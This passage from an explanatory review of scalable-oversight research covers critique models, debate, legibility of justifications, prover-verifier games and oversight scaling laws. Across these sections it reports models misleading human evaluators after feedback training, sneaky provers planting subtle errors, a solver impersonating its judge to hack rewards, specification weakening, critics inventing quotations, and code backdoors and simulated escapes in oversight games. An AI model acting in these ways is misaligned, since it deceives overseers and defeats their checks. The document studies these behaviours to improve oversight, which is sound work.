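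Other contractors received CriticGPT's comments and could edit them before submitting a review. Their reviews were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. These reviews contained fewer invented and trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than unaided reviews did. The contractors often deleted comments but added them less often. They therefore helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, and were unlikely to catch bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

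McAleese and colleagues also applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw flawless-rated answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. Part of the difference must come from CriticGPT picking out the more doubtful answers. Some reviewers may also have believed wrong critiques, since these answers, unlike the tampered code, had no known bug to check the critiques against.

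Most of the code was short, and the researchers didn't study complex bugs that spread over many lines and may be hard to explain. A critique is least likely to give the reader a quick test in these cases. The researchers also didn't measure whether training on the improved ratings produced a better model.

Later work has used critiques in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues, this gave the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. They also describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved their mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

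### How good the opponent has to be

A critique or a debate can reduce the judge's task to a check as simple as finding where a path crosses a wall. In the maze experiments, people could find the crossing themselves by following the path. But in a debate over a large program, judges rely on the opponent to find the flaw, and the opponent may miss it.

Even skilled human debaters missed useful evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong. GPT-4 was worse than the human debaters at responding to its opponent's arguments, which may be why debates between copies of it did no better than consultancy. In 25 percent of the debates they got wrong, judges had made the mistake of deciding after one round, before either side could answer the other.

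*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges weaker than the model they were judging. Debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also describes earlier tests of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. But success rates in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger.

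A strong opponent also needs roughly the same knowledge as the other system. Irving, replying to a comment on prover-estimator debate, said the theory assumes the two systems have similar knowledge and computing power. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Using two copies of the same model avoids this, but the copies may share the same gaps and errors. If both treat the same false claim as true, neither will challenge it, and the judge won't find out that it needed checking.

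## Do explanations become easier to check as models improve?

An opponent in a debate can only point out mistakes it detects, and more capable models should detect more of them. They should also explain their own answers better. But they can write better explanations for wrong answers too, so progress could make errors either easier or harder to catch. On balance, the evidence so far suggests that errors become harder to catch, though much of it is weaker than it first appears.

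### A score that blind acceptance can't raise

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's justification (the reasoning or explanation it shows with an answer) helps a reader judge whether the answer is right. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a reader judged it correctly without the justification. They then measured how often readers who saw the justification judged correctly in each group, and averaged the four rates.

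Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a reader accepts all of them:

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly by a reader who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted without the justification | 80 | 100% |
| Right, rejected without the justification | 10 | 100% |
| Wrong, rejected without the justification | 6 | 0% |
| Wrong, accepted without the justification | 4 | 0% |

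This reader judges 90 of the 100 answers correctly, but the balanced score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5 out of a possible 1. A reader who rejects everything also scores 0.5, and so does one who never changes a judgment because of the justification.

Seven models answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, two in mathematics and three on factual knowledge. The readers judging these answers were mostly three small language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could reason briefly before judging a bare answer, but had to judge immediately when they saw a justification, so some of their mistakes with justifications may come from not reasoning first. This restriction applied equally to all seven models' answers, so it matters less when comparing those models.

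### Wrong answers from stronger models

More accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores, and the loss was concentrated on their wrong answers. These are the results on MMLU, the exam questions that Bowman and colleagues also used:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught, if missed without the justification | Wrong answers caught, if also caught without it | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
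| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 47.9% | 84.4% | 0.654 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 32.9% | 65.7% | 0.629 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 62.8% | 32.0% | 83.5% | 0.648 |
| Qwen3 | 71.2% | 42.6% | 56.8% | 0.639 |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 7.3% | 19.8% | 0.539 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 16.6% | 35.3% | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5.2% | 27.5% | 0.563 |

Among right answers that readers had rejected without a justification, they accepted 93 percent after reading DeepSeek-V3's justifications and 41 percent after reading OLMo2-7B's. Among wrong answers they had rejected without a justification, they accepted 73 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 16 percent for OLMo2-7B. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was about 21 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 25 for OLMo2-7B. In these cases, DeepSeek-V3's justifications were much more persuasive but didn't better help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

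Llama4-Maverick is an exception to this pattern on MATH500, a set of competition problems. It was right 90.3 percent of the time and had the highest balanced score of the seven models, 0.833. So a highly accurate model can still make errors that are easy to spot, although nobody knows why that happened here.

Question difficulty also confounds the table's comparison between models. Stronger models make mistakes on harder questions, which would be harder to judge whichever model answered them. Sorting answers by whether readers could judge them unaided corrects for only part of this difference in difficulty. A fairer test would compare two models' justifications on questions that both got wrong.

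The strongest models also made very few mistakes on the easier benchmarks. Qwen3 was wrong on about 2 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. That would be about four out of 200, and some of those may be errors in the answer key. Grading could have distorted the MMLU results too, because the researchers counted a reply as wrong if their software couldn't find a letter choice in it. Grok-4's accuracy of 71.6 percent is surprisingly low for a leading model of its time. If some of its "wrong" answers were right but in an unexpected format, the readers who accepted them were correct to do so.

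A lower balanced score also doesn't mean that readers accept more errors overall. On GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B was wrong 22.1 percent of the time, and readers accepted between 24 and 40 percent of its wrong answers, depending on the group, or between five and nine errors per 100 questions. DeepSeek-V3 was wrong only 4.1 percent of the time, so although readers accepted most of its errors, that came to only three or four per 100 questions. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore better for someone who just wants correct answers, but worse for an overseer who wants to find out when the system is wrong.

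### What training changed

Zhu and colleagues followed two small model families, Tulu and OLMo, through successive stages of training to separate the effect of training from other differences between models. Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers, then train it on raters' preferences (preference training).

On GSM8K, preference training raised Tulu's accuracy from 65.9 to 82.2 percent but made its errors harder to catch. When readers had missed a wrong answer without a justification, seeing one helped them catch the error 71.7 percent of the time before preference training and 60.2 percent after. This rate recovered to 65.6 percent in the final version. OLMo's rate fell less at the same stage, from 61.2 to 57.4 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all justifications more fluent, which removes clues to which ones are wrong.

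The paper concludes that training greatly improves accuracy but does little for the balanced score, which is a bit too pessimistic about training as a whole. Between the untrained starting point and the final version, the score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 in all eight reported combinations of model family and benchmark. Preference training lowered the score only on GSM8K. But the overall gains came almost entirely from readers accepting more right answers. Their ability to catch wrong ones stayed about the same on average and fell for Tulu on both mathematics benchmarks.

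### Students and small models as readers

Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 university students on 40 answers to MATH500 problems. The students had all passed a test in which they judged similar answers. Each judged eight answers with justifications and eight without, and couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator. They were right 83.6 percent of the time without justifications and 80.9 percent with them.

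The difference is about four judgments out of about 150 of each kind, which could easily be chance. The study gives no sign that justifications helped these students, but it is too small to show that justifications harmed them. The students could also do much of the mathematics themselves, so they needed explanations less than an overseer would when checking work beyond their ability.

The small language models benefited much more. On the same 40 answers, their accuracy rose from 55.0 percent when they judged a bare answer immediately to 84.8 percent when they saw the justification. The researchers had picked about half of the answers because a model had misjudged them without a justification, which kept the starting figure low. The models also reached 85.0 percent without a justification when they could reason briefly first. So the justifications seem to have replaced work the models could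 have done themselves, and they might help less on problems the checker couldn't solve even with more time.

### Rewriting the justifications

Although Vasconcelos and colleagues had shown that an explanation works better when it takes less effort to use, clearer writing did not reliably help in tests by Zhu and colleagues. They had a small model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in more precise language, or more concisely. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered the score for every model tested. Numbering the steps makes an argument easier to read, but a false step can still look just as plausible.

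Adding expressions of doubt didn't help much either. The researchers used three measures of the model's confidence to find its least confident answers, then had those answers rewritten to sound uncertain. This usually worked no better than making every answer sound uncertain, because the models were often as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Two methods did work, and both added information missing from the original justification. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with other answers to the same problem, then rewrote it to point out steps where they disagreed. This raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08 in all six combinations of model and benchmark. For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim separately, and the rewritten justification included a visible note beside any claim that Sonnet found to be false or couldn't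 verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09, again in all six combinations.

Neither method solves the overseer's problem. Comparing answers fails when they all contain the same mistake, and it didn't reliably help on factual questions. The fact-checking method needs a checker that knows more than the model being checked, and no such checker is available when overseeing the strongest model. Readers who see a note that a claim is false may also simply believe the note, so the higher scores don't show that readers checked more themselves. Zhu and colleagues tried both methods only on models with seven or eight billion parameters, whose mistakes are probably easier to find.

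### Reasoning that a weaker model can use

Many models now write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Developers usually reward this reasoning only for leading to a correct answer, so it may leave out steps that a weaker checker needs. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission questions.

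Much weaker models were given the beginning of a trace, ranging from a small part to the whole, and asked to finish the problem. Transfer utility is how often the weaker model gets the right answer, averaged over these lengths. A trace scores well if its early parts help, and poorly if the weaker model succeeds only when given nearly all of it.

The correlation between a model's accuracy and its transfer utility was −0.39, a weak tendency for more accurate models to be less helpful. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81 percent, but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, however, ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks on the two measures was only about −0.17. Because the sample is so small, the study is limited evidence that accuracy makes reasoning less helpful, though it better supports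 the claim that accuracy doesn't guarantee helpful reasoning.

Helping someone finish a problem is also different from helping them catch an error. Roytburg and colleagues calculated transfer utility only from problems that the models solved correctly, so they ran a separate test in which weak models judged whether traces were right or wrong. In mathematics, the judges raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher transfer utility. On the science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for trace length. They think the subjects differ because a checker can redo a calculation shown in a trace but can't work out a scientific fact it doesn't know.

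No people read the traces, and people might want something quite different from them. Long traces tended to help the weaker models more, whereas a person might give up on several thousand words of reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues also found that scores from three reward models, which developers use to grade outputs in training, were almost unrelated to transfer utility. Training on those scores would therefore do little to make a model write out the steps that a weaker reader needs.

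### Feedback training and convincing mistakes

The best-known evidence that training can make errors more convincing to people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using automated rewards in place of human ratings. People judged answers the models gave before and after this training. On questions about long stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. On programming problems, 10 students had 10 minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

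Training made the models' answers more popular with evaluators but barely more correct. To measure overreliance fairly, the researchers looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
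| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the story questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, chose misleading passages and contradicted themselves less. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier version's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

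The experiment now looks much less like ordinary training than it first did. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story text. The trained model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

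Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story setups with a newer model, and gave both that model and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original training it had stayed near 50. They also found that some problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, but only about a third of them. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's wrong answers would still have fooled more people. The original team defended the missing information as realistic, since human raters often can't read everything either.

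The critique is convincing for ordinary training. Developers normally give a model the text it needs, and giving the right answer is then often the easiest way to earn approval. But the faulty setup is a reasonable model of another situation, in which the grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones and the system can't find the right answer either. Training can then only make the system more persuasive. The original study also included models trained on a reward for correctness, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The training reward therefore seems to matter more than the model's improvement.

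Explanations can also mislead people when the model has not been specially trained to persuade. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a user study in which participants could not verify the answers they saw. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the fact made them more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Only one of the formats tested helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

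### Oversight across a widening gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system pulls ahead. They express ability in Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. If the opponent is *d* points ahead, a player's chance is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

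Equal players each win half the time. A player 200 points behind should win about 24 percent of games, and one 400 points behind about 9 percent.

Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then had models play four games in which one side tries to oversee and the other tries to escape oversight, and rated them separately in each role. They fitted lines through the results to project how an overseer would do against a system with a much higher general rating.

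At a gap of 400 general points, the projected success rate was 51.7 percent for judging debates, 13.5 percent for identifying a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for detecting secretly altered code and 9.4 percent for preventing a simulated escape. The rate for debate is by far the highest, but it is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing between the two sides.

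These figures already assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Adding steps narrows the capability gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only about 51 percent of the time.

The numbers are projections that go fairly far beyond the data, since the models' general ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377 and no pair was 400 points apart. Chatbot Arena ratings also reflect how much people like a model's answers, not just its ability. The overseen models were following instructions to deceive, and their behavior may not resemble the errors of a model trained to seek approval.

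The separate results for each role are somewhat more encouraging. More capable models were better at judging debates, but as debaters they were no better at misleading judges. They also inserted more working backdoors into code, but each working backdoor was no harder to detect. The debate projection is poor mainly because less capable models judge debates poorly, so improving the judge could help even if the debaters keep getting stronger.

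### Asking for better evidence

Most of these studies measured the explanations that models give by default. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used each model's ordinary chat format and didn't ask for anything that a weaker reader could easily check. A stronger model may be able to provide much better evidence on request. It may be able to write a formal proof for a proof assistant to check, and it may be better at finding the one input that makes a program fail or the passage that settles a factual question.

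Greater ability can make a missing certificate stronger evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and only right answers can come with a valid certificate. If the model can supply one for half of its right answers, about 18 percent of its answers without certificates are wrong. If it can supply one for 95 percent of its right answers, that share rises to about 69 percent. The overseer can then reject answers without certificates much more confidently, without understanding the subject any better.

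This is a good reason to expect oversight to improve in mathematics and in parts of programming. But it applies only where wrong answers can't get a certificate, and a model can write an ordinary explanation for a wrong answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam. Adding a red herring to the questions sharply reduced both correct answers and correct reasoning, but the models still gave an explanation 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.2 percent without one, and the explanations were about as coherent as before.

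## Can models be trained to give answers that people can check?

Developers can reward a model during training for solutions that a weaker checker can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). People found the resulting solutions easier to check than those of a model trained only to be right. But the researchers had the right answers throughout, which an overseer often won't have.

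### The prover-verifier game

The method is a game between two language models. A large one, the prover, writes step-by-step solutions to problems. A much smaller one, the verifier, scores each solution by how likely it seems to be correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier trains on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains against that verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and score highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and score highly.
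3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones that worked, to the training material for the next verifier.

The next verifier therefore learns from the tricks that fooled the last one, and the sneaky prover has to find subtler ones. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a word problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36, which most readers would notice. In the third round, its arithmetic was right, but it had made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which made the father 75. To catch this, a reader has to compare the solution with the question.

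Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness means the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of these solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind, including one trying to mislead it.

The prover's reward, *r*(*v*, *q*), depends on the verifier's score *v* and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. If it does (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one), *q* is 1, and otherwise *q* is 0. The theory requires that

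- *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for any two scores, and
- *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂.

A solution that fits the role always receives a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones receive higher rewards.

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns an idealized game in which the verifier first commits to a rule for accepting solutions, and the prover then responds as well as possible. The game is in equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its behavior. The theorem shows that a verifier and a helpful prover are part of an equilibrium exactly when they satisfy completeness and soundness. If the rule accepted even one incorrect solution, a perfect sneaky prover would find it, and the verifier would have done better with a different rule.

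Several of the theorem's assumptions don't hold for real models. The idealized prover can give any response to any problem, but a language model can produce only some responses, and they vary from one attempt to the next. Training also isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Finally, the proof assumes that at least one possible verifier makes no mistakes, but that verifier might solve every problem itself, without needing the prover's explanation. So the theorem shows that the game rewards the right behavior, but not that a checker too weak to solve the problems can become reliable.

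The reward in the main experiment departs from the theory. Any solution that scores below the average for its problem gets −1, correct or not. A helpful prover is therefore penalized more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for an incorrect one that scores 0.2 above average (−0.2). A reward that always put correctness first worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of finding errors.

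### What training did to the solutions

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems, plus about 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. In the main experiment, the prover's pretraining used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's.

For comparison, they trained the prover only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a verifier that tries to work out the answer from the question and the model's reasoning.

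Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, half of them correct. People had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper, and they made nearly 16,000 judgments in total. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimized ones. The paper gives human accuracy only in charts, on a scale from 65 to 85 percent, and nearly doubling the errors within that range means accuracy fell by roughly 15 percentage points.

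The game avoided this loss. By the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover was also much more accurate than the starting model.

But the model trained with the game was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. The game achieved about half of the improvement that training for correctness did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60 percent for the model trained with the game and 80 percent for the one trained only for correctness.

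A loss of accuracy this large could cancel much of the benefit of legibility. Suppose people judge legible solutions correctly 85 percent of the time and less legible ones 70 percent of the time, whether the solution is right or wrong. Out of 100 problems, the legible model gets 40 wrong, and people accept 6 of those answers. The more accurate but less legible model gets 20 wrong, and people also accept 6 of those. If the legible model were also 80 percent accurate, people would accept only 3 wrong answers.

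### Small verifiers in place of people

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training a model to write solutions a small model could check also made the solutions easier for people to check. This is the study's most encouraging result for oversight, because small models cost less than human judges. But the main human study used solutions from the helpful prover, so the incorrect ones were mistakes by a model trained to be correct.

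The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions comes from a pilot with only 10 people, who had a minute to judge each solution. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over successive rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and the researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed. Still, a decline would be unsurprising, because each new verifier trained on the tricks that had fooled earlier ones and the people didn't. A verifier can therefore become more robust to misleading solutions while people remain easy to fool.

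The human study also gives little evidence about work beyond people's ability. Most adults can solve grade-school problems in a few minutes, so the participants mainly lacked time, although the small verifier may have lacked the ability to solve some of the problems. Nobody has shown that the same training would help people check mathematics they couldn't do even with unlimited time.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training behaved similarly with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues think a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, while a large one may make mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily predict,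 but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Developers can't control how far a future system will exceed the people overseeing it, as they can control the size of a verifier.

Small models don't always respond to arguments as people do, as Carro and colleagues found with debate. Developers would therefore need to keep testing with people, especially as the solutions move further from school mathematics.

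A verifier may also seem more reliable than it is when the model trying to mislead it is only following instructions. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and instructions to defend wrong ones. The verifier, a smaller model called Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer 6 percent of the time, or 9 percent when Sonnet was told that the verifier was smaller and that the defense should stay convincing. Sonnet hadn't been trained against its verifier, but the sneaky prover in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues had, and in the early rounds its wrong solutions came to score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

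### A separate model to write the solution

Part of the legibility tax may arise because the prover had to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same written solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to make its work readable. This would also avoid putting pressure on the reasoning itself, since that pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

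Kim and Lee tried this approach. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then froze it. They trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work for a smaller verifier, and rewarded it for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. In its other, "sneaky" role, the translator argued for a wrong answer, and they gave it the correct answer so that it could avoid it.

Kim and Lee prove a theorem much like the earlier one. At equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones. Their definition of completeness no longer requires the prover to solve every problem, which is more realistic. But their proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

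They tested the method on school mathematics with small open models:

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy disappears almost by design, because a translator that keeps the solver's answer is exactly as accurate as the solver. The comparison also probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee note that their version of it did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may be another main cause of its low accuracy.

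Kim and Lee did no human study, so they did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. The helpful translations generally became shorter and more structured. That may help people, but Roytburg and colleagues found that several models with concise reasoning gave weaker models relatively little help.

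The translator also has to translate the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43 percent of its answers on the test. An overseer would want the translation to make a mistake easier to see. In the idealized game, however, the translator gets more reward for making a wrong answer more convincing, and only the verifier counteracts this. In the actual training, a translation of a wrong answer got a negative reward if it scored above average and an even larger penalty if it scored below average. The translator therefore did best by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average.

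### Proofs and programs

Comparing final answers isn't enough to train a model to write good proofs, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and many theorems have no number to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs written by an AI model. Complete proofs got 1, proofs with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs got 0. The researchers then trained a verifier to find errors and predict the mathematicians' scores.

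A verifier trained only on scores can give a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that don't exist. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. When they used its judgments in training, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although this same model graded the reports.

The prover then trained against the verifier, writing a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. The proof's score counted for 76 percent of the reward and the quality of the assessment for 24 percent. A prover that writes a worthless proof and correctly describes its flaws can earn a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. An overseer could use this kind of training to encourage a model to point out its own errors, as long as the verifier can tell whether the assessment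 is accurate.

Later proofs were harder to grade, so Shao and colleagues gradually automated the scoring. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and further checks confirmed or dismissed the errors it reported. If no analysis found a real error, the proof got full marks. This procedure replaced human grading in the last two rounds, and its scores agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. Mathematicians graded the final system's competition proofs, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

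This is better evidence for oversight than a test with known final answers, because the verifier can judge a new proof without a reference solution. Repeating the check also helps when a single check catches an error only some of the time. On the hardest problems, the system kept revising until it ran out of attempts or a proof passed 64 checks. If each check had an independent 10 percent chance of finding a given flaw, all 64 would miss it about once in 850 cases.

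But if the model can't recognize a certain kind of error at all, checking a proof 64 times is no better than checking it once. The automated scoring would give a proof with such an error full marks, and the next verifier would be trained to accept it. Mathematicians can find these errors in solutions to competition problems, but they may not be able to in work beyond their own ability. Shao and colleagues also didn't test whether the proofs became easier for less skilled readers to check. In the final system, the same model wrote and verified the proofs.

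For computer programs, a formal verifier can replace the human graders. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a system writes precise specifications of what programs should do, tries to write programs that meet them, and learns from the verifier's results. The verifier accepts a program only if it meets its specification, so the system can keep creating new training problems without an answer key.

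A model that can change the specification can earn reward more easily. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes how a model can weaken a requirement until it is trivially true, exclude difficult inputs or add an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. For instance, if a sorting program only has to return a list in the right order, it can always return an empty list. The paper adds an audit that can overrule the verifier.

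### Training without an answer key

These methods all have a reliable way to score at least part of the work, using an answer key, a group of experts or a formal verifier. They show that developers can train models to give checkable answers on tasks where correctness can be scored, but oversight is hardest on tasks without such scoring.

Developers sometimes have only a partial check. For example, a program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes may still have errors the test doesn't cover. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies how to train models with such checks. Where no ordinary test exists, a language model looks for specific errors, because finding an error is easier than confirming there are none, but this model can still reject valid solutions.

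Training through debate needs no answer key if an AI judge chooses the winner. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that such training made judges more accurate, after earlier attempts had produced no significant gain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one Gemini model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favored the solver, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

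Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's accuracy eventually fell even though its rewards kept rising. With a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent. The peak was 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers.

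The gain of about two points is small, but the stability matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. This is probably the best evidence so far that training without known answers can resist manipulation of a weaker judge.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that people would be able to check the answers. No people took part, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. When the critic could write without a length limit, it won almost every time by overwhelming the judge with text, so the researchers set a limit. Critics often invented quotations or made false claims about the solution when the judge was deliberately weakened. Accuracy still improved, so training can produce better answers even when the arguments about them are unreliable.

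The same study found that recognizing an error is easier to learn than demonstrating it. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers used the correct answers to train it, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or judged too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. A capable system might therefore detect a wrong answer and still be unable to show a weaker checker that it is wrong.

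Better rules for debate don't necessarily solve these problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models with prover-estimator debate. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but found that the incentives still failed in practice.

A developer could instead train for checkability on questions with known answers and hope that the model explains its answers to other questions just as clearly. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training on many different subjects might make this work, but they used only one dataset and didn't test the idea. Researchers could test it well by training a model for checkability on mathematics and programming, then asking non-experts to judge its answers to medical or legal questions without seeing the correct answers, which experts would hold. If the non-experts caught more errors than they did in the model's answers from before the training,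 developers would have some reason to expect the benefit to carry over to questions that even experts can't answer.

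## If the answer cannot be checked, can the reasoning be checked instead?

When nobody can check an answer, an overseer may still be able to examine the reasoning behind it. This requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes how the system actually reached its answer. Faithfulness made no difference in the mazes, because a drawn path that crosses a wall exposes a wrong exit whether or not the system used that path to choose the exit.

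### When faithfulness matters

Fok and Weld claim that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, citing psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people often solve a problem by fast intuition and then justify the answer with slower reasoning. The justification is unfaithful because it isn't how they found the answer, but someone else can still use it to check the answer. By contrast, a list of all the numerical weights in a large linear model shows how the model made its prediction but is too long to help anyone check that prediction.

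This argument works only if the answer can be checked. Suppose an AI system recommends one of two school policies whose effects will take 30 years to appear, and cites accurate research that doesn't settle which policy is better. If the system chose the policy because the person asking seemed to prefer it, the explanation leaves out the fact that would most change that person's mind. A faithful explanation would include that fact, and the person could see that it is a bad reason without knowing much about education.

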